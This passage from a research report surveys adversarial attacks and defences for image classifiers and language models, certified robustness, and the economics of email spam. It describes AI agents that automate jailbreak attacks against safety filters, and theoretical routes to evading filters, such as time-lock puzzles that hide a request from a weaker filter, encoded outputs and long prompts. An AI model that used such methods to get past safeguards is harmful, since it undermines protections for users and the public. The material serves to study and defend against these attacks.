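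With images, the failure of a strong automatic attack is decent evidence of robustness, as long as the gradient isn't hidden. The same kind of search works much less well on text, because words can't be changed by small amounts as colour values can, and swapping one word for another may alter a model's answer in ways that are hard to predict. On a subset of the tasks in the 2025 study, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded every time.

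It is also harder to tell whether an attack has worked. Anyone can see that an image classifier is wrong when it labels a school bus an ostrich, but it takes expertise to decide whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon. Testers usually leave that decision to another language model, and these judges are unreliable. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that attackers can manipulate them, and that their robustness depends heavily on which model is used and how its instructions are worded.

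Even occasional mistakes by the judge add up, because testers commonly count an attack as successful if the judge flags any one of many answers. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, an attack that produces a hundred harmless answers has an 87% chance of counting as a success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case in which the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for such false alarms. These errors make defences look worse than they are, but they don't explain the failure of the twelve language model defences, because Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

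Small samples add more noise. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that the usual collections contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that some papers use only 40 or 50. If an attack works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 42% to 58%. Even an attack that works 5% of the time will fail on all of 50 requests in about one test in thirteen, so a clean record doesn't show that a defence stops every attack. Results also depend on technical details. When Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same Llama model with several reasonable settings, its success rate varied between 71% and 85%. A new defence that appears to lower attack success by ten points may therefore have had no effect.

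### Can AI do the re-testing?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed its own attack. If that were still true, the supply of experts would limit both honest re-testing and real attacks. The *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark measures how far AI agents can replace those experts in attacking image defences. An agent receives a defence's code and must write a program that produces adversarial examples. It succeeds if those examples reduce the defended network's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

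*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can break known defences. The team searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations running. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course that rewrote known defences to be short and easy to analyse. In March 2025, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research implementations. Attacking each defence cost about 50 cents. By the final version in July, a combination of the best agents had broken 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research implementations.

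The other 63% did not survive in the sense used for the 44, since the agents mostly failed at the programming. In the March tests, the agent that did best on real code got only 31 of the 51 defences into a form it could work with, and no agent broke any of the 16 written for an outdated version of a software library. Messy code protects a defence only until someone tidies it up, and AI agents have become much better at programming since 2025.

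More recent agents have also begun to improve the attacks themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), agents such as Claude Code developed new attacks from a library of more than 30 published methods. Against an OpenAI safety filter, the best published method succeeded on 48% of requests about weapons of mass destruction and the best new one on 80%. The test used only 40 requests, but a second, independent run reached 75%. Against the large version of Meta SecAlign, the new methods raised the success rate from 82% to 100%, although the agents had developed them on other models. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known attacks, which is also how human experts broke the thirteen image defences in 2020. *Claudini* argues that automated attacks of this kind should be the minimum test for any new defence. The methods need access to a model's internals, so a company can run them on its own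 models, but outsiders can't run them directly on models that the company keeps on its servers.

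## Can a defence be proved to hold, and against how large an attack?

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed. Experts at least partly broke 42 of the 44 defences counted above, but a certified defence will withstand later attacks within its limit if the proof is correct. The limits proved for image classifiers have grown since 2019 but are still smaller than those used in the standard tests. For language models, the proofs cover a small number of added or changed words, and several theorems suggest that some stronger guarantees are impossible.

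### Randomised smoothing

The most widely used method for large image classifiers is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection it gives. It can be wrapped around any classifier and has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the noise shifts every value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
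2. Run the classifier on every copy and count the labels. The most common label is the answer.
3. Calculate from the vote how far an attacker could move the image before another label might win.

The formula for the last step is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the safe radius, the distance within which no attack can change the answer. pA is the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets the winning label, and pB is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33.

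Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99% of noisy copies of a photograph "cat" and 1% "dog". Then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The proof rests on the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the attacked image. If the attacker moves the image only a little, the clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes must carry over. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes, given the original result. It is one that splits the cloud with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. With two labels, even this classifier still gives the right label to a share of

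Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − *d*/σ)

of the copies after a move of distance *d*. In the example, the vote for "cat" can fall from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5 and to 63% at 1.0. It reaches 50% at 1.16, where the guarantee ends. The argument assumes nothing about how the classifier works, and Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote alone can't justify a larger radius.

Nobody knows pA exactly, so the program estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the calculated radius was too large. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

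The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can't certify much more than 4σ. A larger radius therefore needs more noise, which makes the picture harder to recognise. The smoothed ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly with σ at 0.25, but 44% with σ at 1.

### How far is a radius of 1.16?

The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in their colour values. A radius of 1 lets the attacker change one value by its full range, which is 255 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or change a hundred values by 25 steps each or a thousand by 8 each. A radius of 1.16 allows changes 16% larger. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over an ImageNet photograph, which has about 150,000 colour values, can move each value by less than one step.

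The standard tests allow much larger total changes. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who changes all 3,072 values by 8 moves the image a distance of 1.74. On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4, the distance is 6.1. A certificate of this kind would need radii at least this large to cover every attack the tests allow.

The table shows the best certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a proven radius of at least the stated size. The first row comes from Cohen and colleagues, the next two from a comparison in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), and the last from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025).

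| Year | Main ingredient | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Training on noisy images | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| 2021 | Best of several improved training methods | 57% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| 2022 | Ready-made noise remover and classifier | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| 2025 | Classifier trained on the noise remover's worst errors | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

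The jump in 2022 came from diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures, as a smoothed classifier must. Carlini and colleagues put one in front of an existing classifier, without further training either, and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 by 14 percentage points. The classifier alone got 88.6% of unaltered images right. After smoothing, it got 82.8% right, and 71.1% with a certificate at that radius. Ordinary classifiers often score close to 0% under attack at that distance, so the guarantee is valuable for attacks within the radius.

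Progress since 2022 is less certain than it looks from the table. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the 95% confidence interval around their 64% runs from about 54% to 73%. When they ran a fine-tuned version of the 2022 method with their own classifier, it reached 59% at the same radius, only five images fewer than their new method. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, certified 500 images with a different method and reached 51.2% at a radius of 1.0. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 has changed little since 2019. The best figure was 63.4% in 2019 and 65.5% in 2022, and Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 62.8%. At a radius of 1.0, they reached 46.6%, compared with 39.6% for the best 2019 method.

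The computing time needed for certification has fallen more clearly. Lei and colleagues timed several methods on the same graphics processor. A method that relies on repeated noise removal took 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet photograph, while a version of their own method took six seconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with calculation and reports certification nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy.

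A forecaster who counts only proven robustness still has to accept much lower accuracy than tests show. The best CIFAR-10 network in the standard test withstood AutoAttack on 73.7% of images, with changes that could add up to a distance of 1.74. The best certified figure is 46.6%, at a distance of only 1.0. The comparison isn't exact, because the certificate also covers large changes to a few pixels, which the standard test excludes. A smoothed classifier may also withstand many attacks that its proof doesn't cover.

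### Proofs that go through the network

The other main family of methods, bound propagation, needs no random noise. It starts with the range of values the attacker could give each pixel. It then calculates the range each unit in the first layer could take, uses those ranges to do the same for the second layer, and continues through to the output. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within the limit can work.

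But the ranges become too wide. Suppose a value *x* lies between −1 and 1. The difference *x* − *x* is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each term gives a range of −2 to 2. These errors build up from layer to layer. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues found no method of this family that could handle a network large enough for ImageNet. Exact methods, which avoid these errors, had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 units.

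A related approach is to design the network so that the proof is easy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs. A small change to the image can then cause only a small change in the scores, so the winning label's lead determines a radius within which no change can alter the label. Most earlier networks of this type had at most 32 million parameters, and LipNeXt has up to 2 billion. It classifies 41.0% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly and certifies 22.4% at a radius of 1, compared with 14.2% certified by an earlier network. These proofs are certain, whereas smoothing leaves a small chance of error. However, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images at that radius.

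### From pixels to words

A language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An attacker can't change a token by 3%, so certificates for text usually cover attacks that add or change up to a set number of tokens.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced the simplest certificate, erase-and-check, in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. They designed it to counter automated attacks that add a string of seemingly meaningless tokens to a harmful request. Suppose the developer wants protection against up to 20 tokens added at the end. The program makes 20 shortened versions of the prompt by deleting the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of the 21. If the attacker added no more than 20 tokens, one of these versions is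 the original request, so the attack fails whenever the filter would flag that request.

This proves that the defence's detection rate on attacked requests is at least as high as the filter's detection rate on the same requests without an attack. Kumar and colleagues could therefore certify their defence without running any attacks. A filter based on the language model Llama 2 recognised 92% of 520 harmful requests, and a small specially trained classifier recognised all 120 in its test set. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the two filters let through 97% and 98% of harmless requests, respectively.

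The running cost depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and an attack of up to 20:

- If all the extra tokens are at the end, there are 21 versions to check.
- If they form one block anywhere in the prompt, there are about 2,000.
- If they can be scattered, there are more than 10²⁰.

Kumar and colleagues timed the scattered case on short prompts with their fast classifier. Checking a prompt took 0.3 seconds for up to two erased tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. More checks also mean more chances to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. With the Llama 2 filter, accuracy on harmless prompts fell faster when the block could be anywhere, and the team stopped at 12 tokens. A faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts caught more than 90% of the automated attacks in under 0.03 seconds, but it has no proof.

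SmoothLLM, which Robey (2024) includes in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, is closer to randomised smoothing. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some of the characters in each, and runs the language model on every copy. If most of the answers are refusals, the user gets a refusal. Automated attacks often depend on an exact string of characters, so random changes tend to break them. The model runs once per copy, so ten copies take roughly ten times as much computation as an ordinary answer.

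The proof assumes that an attack stops working once *k* or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually as more characters change. The paper instead assumes only that an attack fails with at least a certain probability after *k* changes, and it estimates that probability from known attacks.

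Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a general condition for defences of this type. Let α be the probability that the model refuses one altered copy of a jailbreak, and *N* the number of copies. The vote produces a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2*N*).

To guarantee a 99% chance of refusal with ten copies, α must be at least 98%, so the vote adds almost nothing to the guarantee. With a hundred copies, 65% is enough. But the vote strengthens whichever answer is more common. If an attacker finds a jailbreak and the model refuses only 35% of its altered copies, a vote over a hundred copies will let it through more than 99% of the time.

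This is weaker than the guarantee for images. Randomised smoothing measures the vote around the original image, and geometry limits how much any small change to the image can shift that vote. The condition for text depends on α for the attacked prompt, which can only be found by trying attacks, and a new attack can have a different α. Lin and colleagues' own defence scrambles each copy and then repairs it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. They report that it withstands both established and adaptive attacks. They also note that erase-and-check and SmoothLLM tend to refuse harmless requests, so some of their protection comes from over-refusal.

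Another kind of certificate avoids assumptions about the attack by hiding parts of the prompt. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) remove random tokens from the changeable part of a prompt and train the model to work with what remains. The guarantee comes from copies of the prompt in which all the attacker's tokens happen to have been removed.

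A simple version shows how limited such guarantees are. Each copy of a 100-token prompt keeps ten random tokens. If an attacker has changed six tokens, 52% of the copies will contain none of them, but with seven changed, only 47% will. So even if the model refused every copy of the original request, a majority vote could guarantee a refusal against at most six changed tokens, and the model would have to recognise the danger from a tenth of the text. Keeping half the tokens would make the request much clearer, but a single changed token would then appear in half the copies, which is enough to remove the guarantee.

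Cheng and colleagues lowered the success rate of one class of automated attacks on the language model Llama-3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. These test results are good, but they cover only particular attacks, and the proof covers only changes within its radius.

### Rewording

The most serious gap in these certificates is that an attacker can reword a request. A customer of the shop whose chatbot is supposed to keep its system prompt private might write "Please print your system prompt" or "What did the shop tell you before I wrote in?" Both are requests for the same information, but they have no words in common. A certificate that covers six changed tokens in the first request doesn't cover the second. Erase-and-check doesn't help either, unless its filter already recognises the second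 request or some part of it.

A limit high enough to cover every rewording would also cover nearly every other sentence of similar length, most of them harmless. The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence and a translation can replace every word while keeping the meaning. With images, a small distance between the original and the altered version usually means that the label should stay the same.

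*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) observes that most defences that work on the prompt, including several with formal guarantees, were built and tested against attacks on individual tokens. It audits six such defences on six open-weight models, with 13,800 recorded results, to see which of the defences' assumptions fail when an attack changes the meaning or framing of a request. It also separates each defence's protection from the model's own tendency to refuse, since a certified wrapper around a model that often refuses can look effective against rewording even if the wrapper contributes nothing.

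Researchers have therefore made the least progress in proving that defences hold against jailbreaks that people write by hand. State 1, as defined earlier, requires a proof against a realistic class of attacks, and no certificate described here comes close to that for an open-ended chatbot.

### Is a general proof impossible?

Three theoretical papers argue that some kinds of safeguard must fail against some attacks. Their conclusions depend on different premises and leave different defences possible, although they sound similar.

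Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of what a language model writes. Part of their argument comes from the theory of computation. A model can write programs, and no procedure can work out what every possible program will do, a limit that Fred Cohen applied to virus detection in the 1980s. No filter can therefore classify every program correctly. But a filter can still stop every harmful program by blocking all those it can't prove harmless, although it will then block some harmless ones too, which is over-refusal.

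Their next argument is that if a model can write its answer in a code that the user can reverse and the filter can't, the filter sees only text that could mean almost anything. This assumes that the model is able and willing to use such a code, and that the filter lets unreadable text through. A developer can work against either assumption, by training the model to refuse to use such codes or by blocking text that the filter can't interpret. This would hinder some harmless users, such as programmers who work with encrypted data.

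Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user could assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones. No filter that judges each answer separately can completely prevent this. However, the user must know enough to divide up the problem, recognise correct answers and combine them. For a dangerous project, that may be most of the expertise the user wanted from the model. A monitor that examines all of an account's activity can also detect patterns that aren't visible in any single answer.

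They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with controls on who can use a model and what it can do. Their argument does not apply to a system that can only choose from a list of approved answers. Such a system would suit a bank's help page, but it would not be a general chatbot.

### Behaviour that is unlikely but possible

Wolf and colleagues, also in 2023, studied the model itself rather than filters. They treated its output as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Training can make the bad source's share very small, but if it stays above zero, a long enough prompt can bring the bad source back, because each sentence that fits the bad source better than the good one makes the text more likely to continue from the bad source.

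Suppose the bad source starts with odds of one to a million, and each sentence of a suitable prompt doubles those odds. After 20 sentences the odds are about even, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. After 27 sentences, the bad source's probability is above 99%. Further training that makes the bad source a thousand times less likely adds only about ten sentences to the attack. Because the necessary length grows with the logarithm of the rarity, developers are unlikely to solve the problem by making harmful answers rarer.

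The theorem assumes that the two sources differ enough for a prompt to favour one of them, that the bad source keeps some probability, and that the attacker can write a long enough prompt. A limit on prompt length can therefore preserve a guarantee. In the example, a model that accepts at most ten sentences would keep the odds below about one in a thousand. The theorem also doesn't apply if training removes a dangerous ability altogether, or if a separate filter recognises the long prompt. The proof shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not how much work it would take to find. If the search took a specialist team several months, the model could still be in state 3 even though the theorem held.

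### Filters that are weaker than the model

Ball and colleagues (2025) showed that some models can't be protected by any filter with much less computing power than they have. Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that hides a message until someone has done a set amount of calculation. If a model can spend ten seconds on a prompt and a filter only a tenth of a second, a request locked in a one-second puzzle would be readable to the model but would look like random characters to the filter. Ball and colleagues construct cases in which no filter limited to so little computation can tell such a prompt from a harmless one. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's answers is too hard.

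This matters commercially because developers like filters that cost much less to run than the model. But the theorem shows that vulnerable models exist, not that every model is vulnerable. The model has to solve the puzzle and then act on what it finds, and a developer can train it not to. The result also depends on standard cryptographic assumptions and on the gap in computing power between the filter and the model. A filter as strong as the model could solve the puzzle too, at perhaps double the running cost. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity could check the request after the model has unlocked it.

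Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from external filters alone and that a model's judgment has to be part of its intelligence. Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to that internal judgment whenever training leaves a small probability of harmful behaviour. Together, the two results make a general proof of safety for an unrestricted chatbot look very unlikely. They are much less useful for predicting whether an attack costs $100 or $1 million, because neither theorem gives the cost of finding a jailbreak against a particular model.

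## How was email spam brought down to a tolerable level?

People with an account at a large email provider now see little spam, even though spam filters have never been proven robust and spammers have always got some messages past them. Unlike most attackers of image classifiers, spammers work for money, so the history of spam shows what happens when defenders make attacks less profitable without making them impossible.

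### Filters that count words

Many early filters relied on handwritten rules. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing some and found the last few per cent of spam very hard to catch. Blocking every message with the word "click" stopped 79.7% of his spam, but also 1.2% of his legitimate mail. Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) proposed a filter that learns from the user's own mail which words distinguish spam from legitimate messages. It is called Bayesian after Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

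The program counts how often each word occurs in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. From these counts it gives each word a probability *p* that a message containing it is spam, with a minimum of 0.01 and a maximum of 0.99. When a new message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…p₁₅ / [p₁p₂…p₁₅ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₅)].

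If P is above 0.9, the message goes to the spam folder.

The formula is easier to follow as odds, because each word multiplies the odds of spam by *p*/(1 − *p*). In Graham's mail, "madam" had a spam probability of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1, and "offers" had 0.96, or 24 to 1. A message with only these two informative words has odds of 2,376 to 1, so P is 99.96%. If the spammer adds "perl", the name of a programming language, which scored 0.01 because Graham's correspondents often used it, the odds fall to 24 to 1 and P to 96%. The filter still blocks the message. If the spammer also adds "python", which also scored 0.01, P falls to about 20% and the message gets through.

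One spam message got past Graham's filter by accident because twelve of its fifteen most informative words, including "perl" and "python", indicated legitimate mail. Those words would have been neutral for most people, so Graham wanted every user to have a personal filter, trained with a "delete as spam" button. That way, spammers would not be able to tune one message to get past everyone's filter.

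On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that a year later the filter still caught more than 99.7% of spam, even though spammers were deliberately adding innocent words. Graham hoped that good filters would eventually make spammers give up. In January 2004, Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years.

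### A game between spammer and filter

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated filtering as a game in which each side knows what the other stands to lose from each choice. The spammer looks for the set of changes that loses the least while bringing a message's score below the filter's threshold. When a message looks innocent, the filter works out which spam messages a sensible spammer would have disguised this way and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam.

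The team tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, including 481 spam messages. An ordinary Bayesian filter missed 94 of them. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the filter designed to account for the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

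The simulated spammer's attack was designed for the ordinary filter, so it was not an adaptive attack on the new one. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides respond to each other for several rounds. When spammers used certain innocent words heavily, the new filter learned to associate those words with spam. The spammers then dropped them, the association faded, and the words became useful again. The new filter's performance kept swinging between two levels, but it beat the ordinary filter in every round.

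Real spammers usually can't see a filter's word probabilities, but they can open an account with the provider, send themselves test messages and check which ones arrive. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) therefore measures a filter's resistance by the number of test messages an attacker needs. It studies filters that add up a weight for each word, including filters like Graham's.

Lowd and Meek's attacker starts with a legitimate message that gets through the filter and changes it step by step toward the spam message. Each step undoes one of the remaining differences, or replaces two differences with one, and the attacker keeps the new version if it still gets through. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message needs at most twice as many changes to the spam as the best possible disguise. They also proved that the number of test messages grows no faster than a fixed power of the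 number of words, so a larger vocabulary alone does not make the search impractical.

Lowd and Meek attacked filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the attacker needed a median of 261,000 test messages against a Bayesian filter and 119,000 against another common type. When the attacker tried only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. Some attacks failed at the outset because the attacker could not find a single word that changed the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek expected a spammer with some knowledge of email to need far fewer messages. They did not determine whether what an attacker learns one day would still work the next against a filter that the provider keeps retraining.

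### Judging the sender

A spammer can easily change the words of a message, but changing where it comes from is harder, so providers also keep blacklists of computers that send spam. To get around these blacklists, spammers turned to botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have hijacked.

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured this from inside a botnet called Storm. The team ran eight infected machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to the computers that sent the spam. They altered the orders so that links in the spam, which Storm would have sent anyway, led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. They also added their own test accounts to the address lists.

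Of the 40,864 hijacked computers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one blacklist. Most of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive any instructions, and half of the others were added within an hour and a half. At most email domains, a computer delivered a smaller share of its messages once it was on the list. The remaining gap in protection was among small domains, many of which seemed to have no effective defenses.

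Blacklists work less well if a spammer can pretend to be someone else. Three technical standards make this harder:

- **SPF** lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving provider can check against a key published by the domain.
- **DMARC** ties these checks to the sender's address that the reader sees, and lets the domain's owner ask providers to reject mail that fails.

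None of these shows that a message is honest or wanted, since a spammer can register a new domain and sign mail from it correctly. But they make it easier to hold each domain responsible for its own mail. In February 2024, Google began requiring all three from anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. These senders must also make marketing mail easy to unsubscribe from and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Users can now get a bulk sender's mail blocked for everyone through Graham's "delete as spam" button.

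Large providers have an advantage here because they see the same campaign arrive in many accounts and can update protection for all their users at once. Reiley and Rao (2012), in the working paper *The Economics of Spam*, argue that such economies of scale helped to concentrate email among a few companies.

### What did 350 million messages earn?

Kanich and colleagues followed one of Storm's campaigns, which advertised an online pharmacy, for 26 days in 2008. The copied website recorded each attempted purchase but took no payment details.

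| Stage | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million | |
| Accepted by a mail server | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

A mail server may accept a message and still put it in the spam folder. About one in 15,000 of these messages reached the inboxes of the team's test accounts at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. Leading providers could therefore already keep almost all of a large campaign out of the inbox in 2008, though one campaign over a short period doesn't show which provider had the best filter.

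The 28 orders were worth $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. The team had altered only about 1.5% of Storm's spam, so it estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign, run continuously, would bring in about $3.5 million a year. A spammer typically received 40–50% of each sale as commission.

### When does spam stop paying?

Let *q* be the number of sales per million messages that reach readers, *m* the spammer's commission on each sale, *c* the cost of sending a million messages, and *b* the share that filters block. The profit per million messages sent is

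(1 − *b*)*qm* − *c*,

so sending stops paying when *b* reaches 1 − *c*/(*qm*).

In 2002, when filters were less common, Graham put the response to spam at no more than 15 per million messages. Suppose each response was a sale and earned the spammer $50, about half the value of a typical Storm order. A million messages that reached readers would then earn $750. The block rate at which the spammer breaks even depends on the price of sending:

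| Price per million messages | Source of the price | Break-even block rate |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | Graham, 2002 | 73% |
| $80 | Kanich and colleagues, 2008 | 89% |
| $20 | Lower end of a 2012 estimate | 97% |

The 2012 estimate of $20–50 per million messages comes from the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley, as quoted in the article *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*. As sending became cheaper, filters had to improve just to keep spam equally unattractive to spammers. Cheap sending also weakens the protection that Lowd and Meek measured. At $80 per million, 261,000 test messages cost about $21, so needing that many tests hinders a spammer only if the provider notices them or changes the filter before they are finished.

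Storm's pharmacy campaign made 0.08 sales per million messages, almost 190 times fewer than Graham's figure. Filters and blacklists explain part of the difference, but readers may also have become more wary. At a 50% commission, the spammer earned about $4 per million messages. Anyone who paid the going rate of $80 per million to have them sent would have lost about 95% of the money.

Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves. Their main expense would then have been the wages of two or three good programmers. If these cost $300,000 a year and the commission came to $1.75 million, the campaign would break even after losing 83% of its sales. If filters were letting through one message in 1,000, they would have to reduce this to about one in 5,800 to cause that loss, raising the block rate from 99.9% to 99.98%. This change would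 hardly show up in a provider's statistics, but it could determine whether the business survived.

Spammers can respond to better filters by sending more, since an extra message costs them almost nothing. They sent about 100 billion messages a day in 2012, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a summary of Rao and Reiley's work. In the published paper, also titled *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in only about $200 million a year worldwide. That is about $5.50 per million messages, close to Storm's $7.86, although the two figures are not independent because Rao and Reiley drew on studies like the Storm one. Defenders had made spam a poor business, but Rao and Reiley put its annual cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion.

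### Cutting off the payments

Filters can make spam unprofitable by reducing the number of people who see it. Another way is to stop those who respond from paying. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part of the business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010 and identified the sellers behind them. Then they placed more than 100 orders for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software, and traced the payments.

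Sellers could easily replace most of what they used. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar, and hosting was plentiful. Banks were much scarcer, and just three, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. Opening an account with a new bank took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers.

Virus Bulletin, in *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from heavy blows before. This was soon tested when brand owners such as Microsoft began to buy from the sellers, identify their banks and complain to Visa and MasterCard, which could fine the banks. According to a manager quoted by Krebs on Security (2012), Visa imposed fines of $25,000 from November 2011 for each website that sold certain branded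 medicines.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales networks for two years, placing orders to see how each took payment. When a network stopped using a payment account that had drawn a complaint, its next payment went through a different bank in 69% of 48 cases, compared with 45% of 185 cases without a complaint. A forced move could be expensive, because banks held part of the sellers' revenue as security, often more than $1 million, and would probably keep it.

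Complaints did less to stop sales completely. The researchers could no longer buy anything in 21% of cases with a complaint and 18% without. The difference was larger for pirated software, at 38% with a complaint and 18% without, though there were only 16 complaints. The software brand owner had pursued every network and each new account it opened. Savage (2013), who worked on all three of these studies of the spam business, reported that 90% of the software networks had closed. The pressure on online pharmacies was less thorough, and more of them survived.

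The survivors lost customers by trying to keep investigators out. Some pharmacies asked first-time buyers for a copy of an identity document. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. In the formula above, losing 90% of sales has the same effect as blocking 90% of the messages that would otherwise have reached readers.

### Which end state did spam reach?

Spammers haven't stopped sending. The security company Kaspersky reported in *Spam and phishing in 2024* that spam made up 47% of all email that year. Google stated in 2023 that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At that rate, up to 15 million a day could still reach inboxes. Google doesn't explain how it counts the messages it misses, so the percentage is best read as a rough indication.

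At the large providers, bulk spam has therefore reached state 3, in which attacks still work but the cost keeps successful ones rare. It isn't in state 2, because a spammer who sends enough messages will always get a few through. This result has lasted for more than a decade, but only because providers keep updating their defences. Its success also depends on missed messages doing little harm. One spam message a week is tolerable, and most people delete it within seconds.

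Spammers now use language models widely, but this has not yet pushed spam back above a tolerable level. Researchers from Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated in 2025 that AI wrote about half of the spam they collected that April. Better wording helps a message get past a filter that counts words, but it does not improve the reputation of the computer or domain that sends the message.

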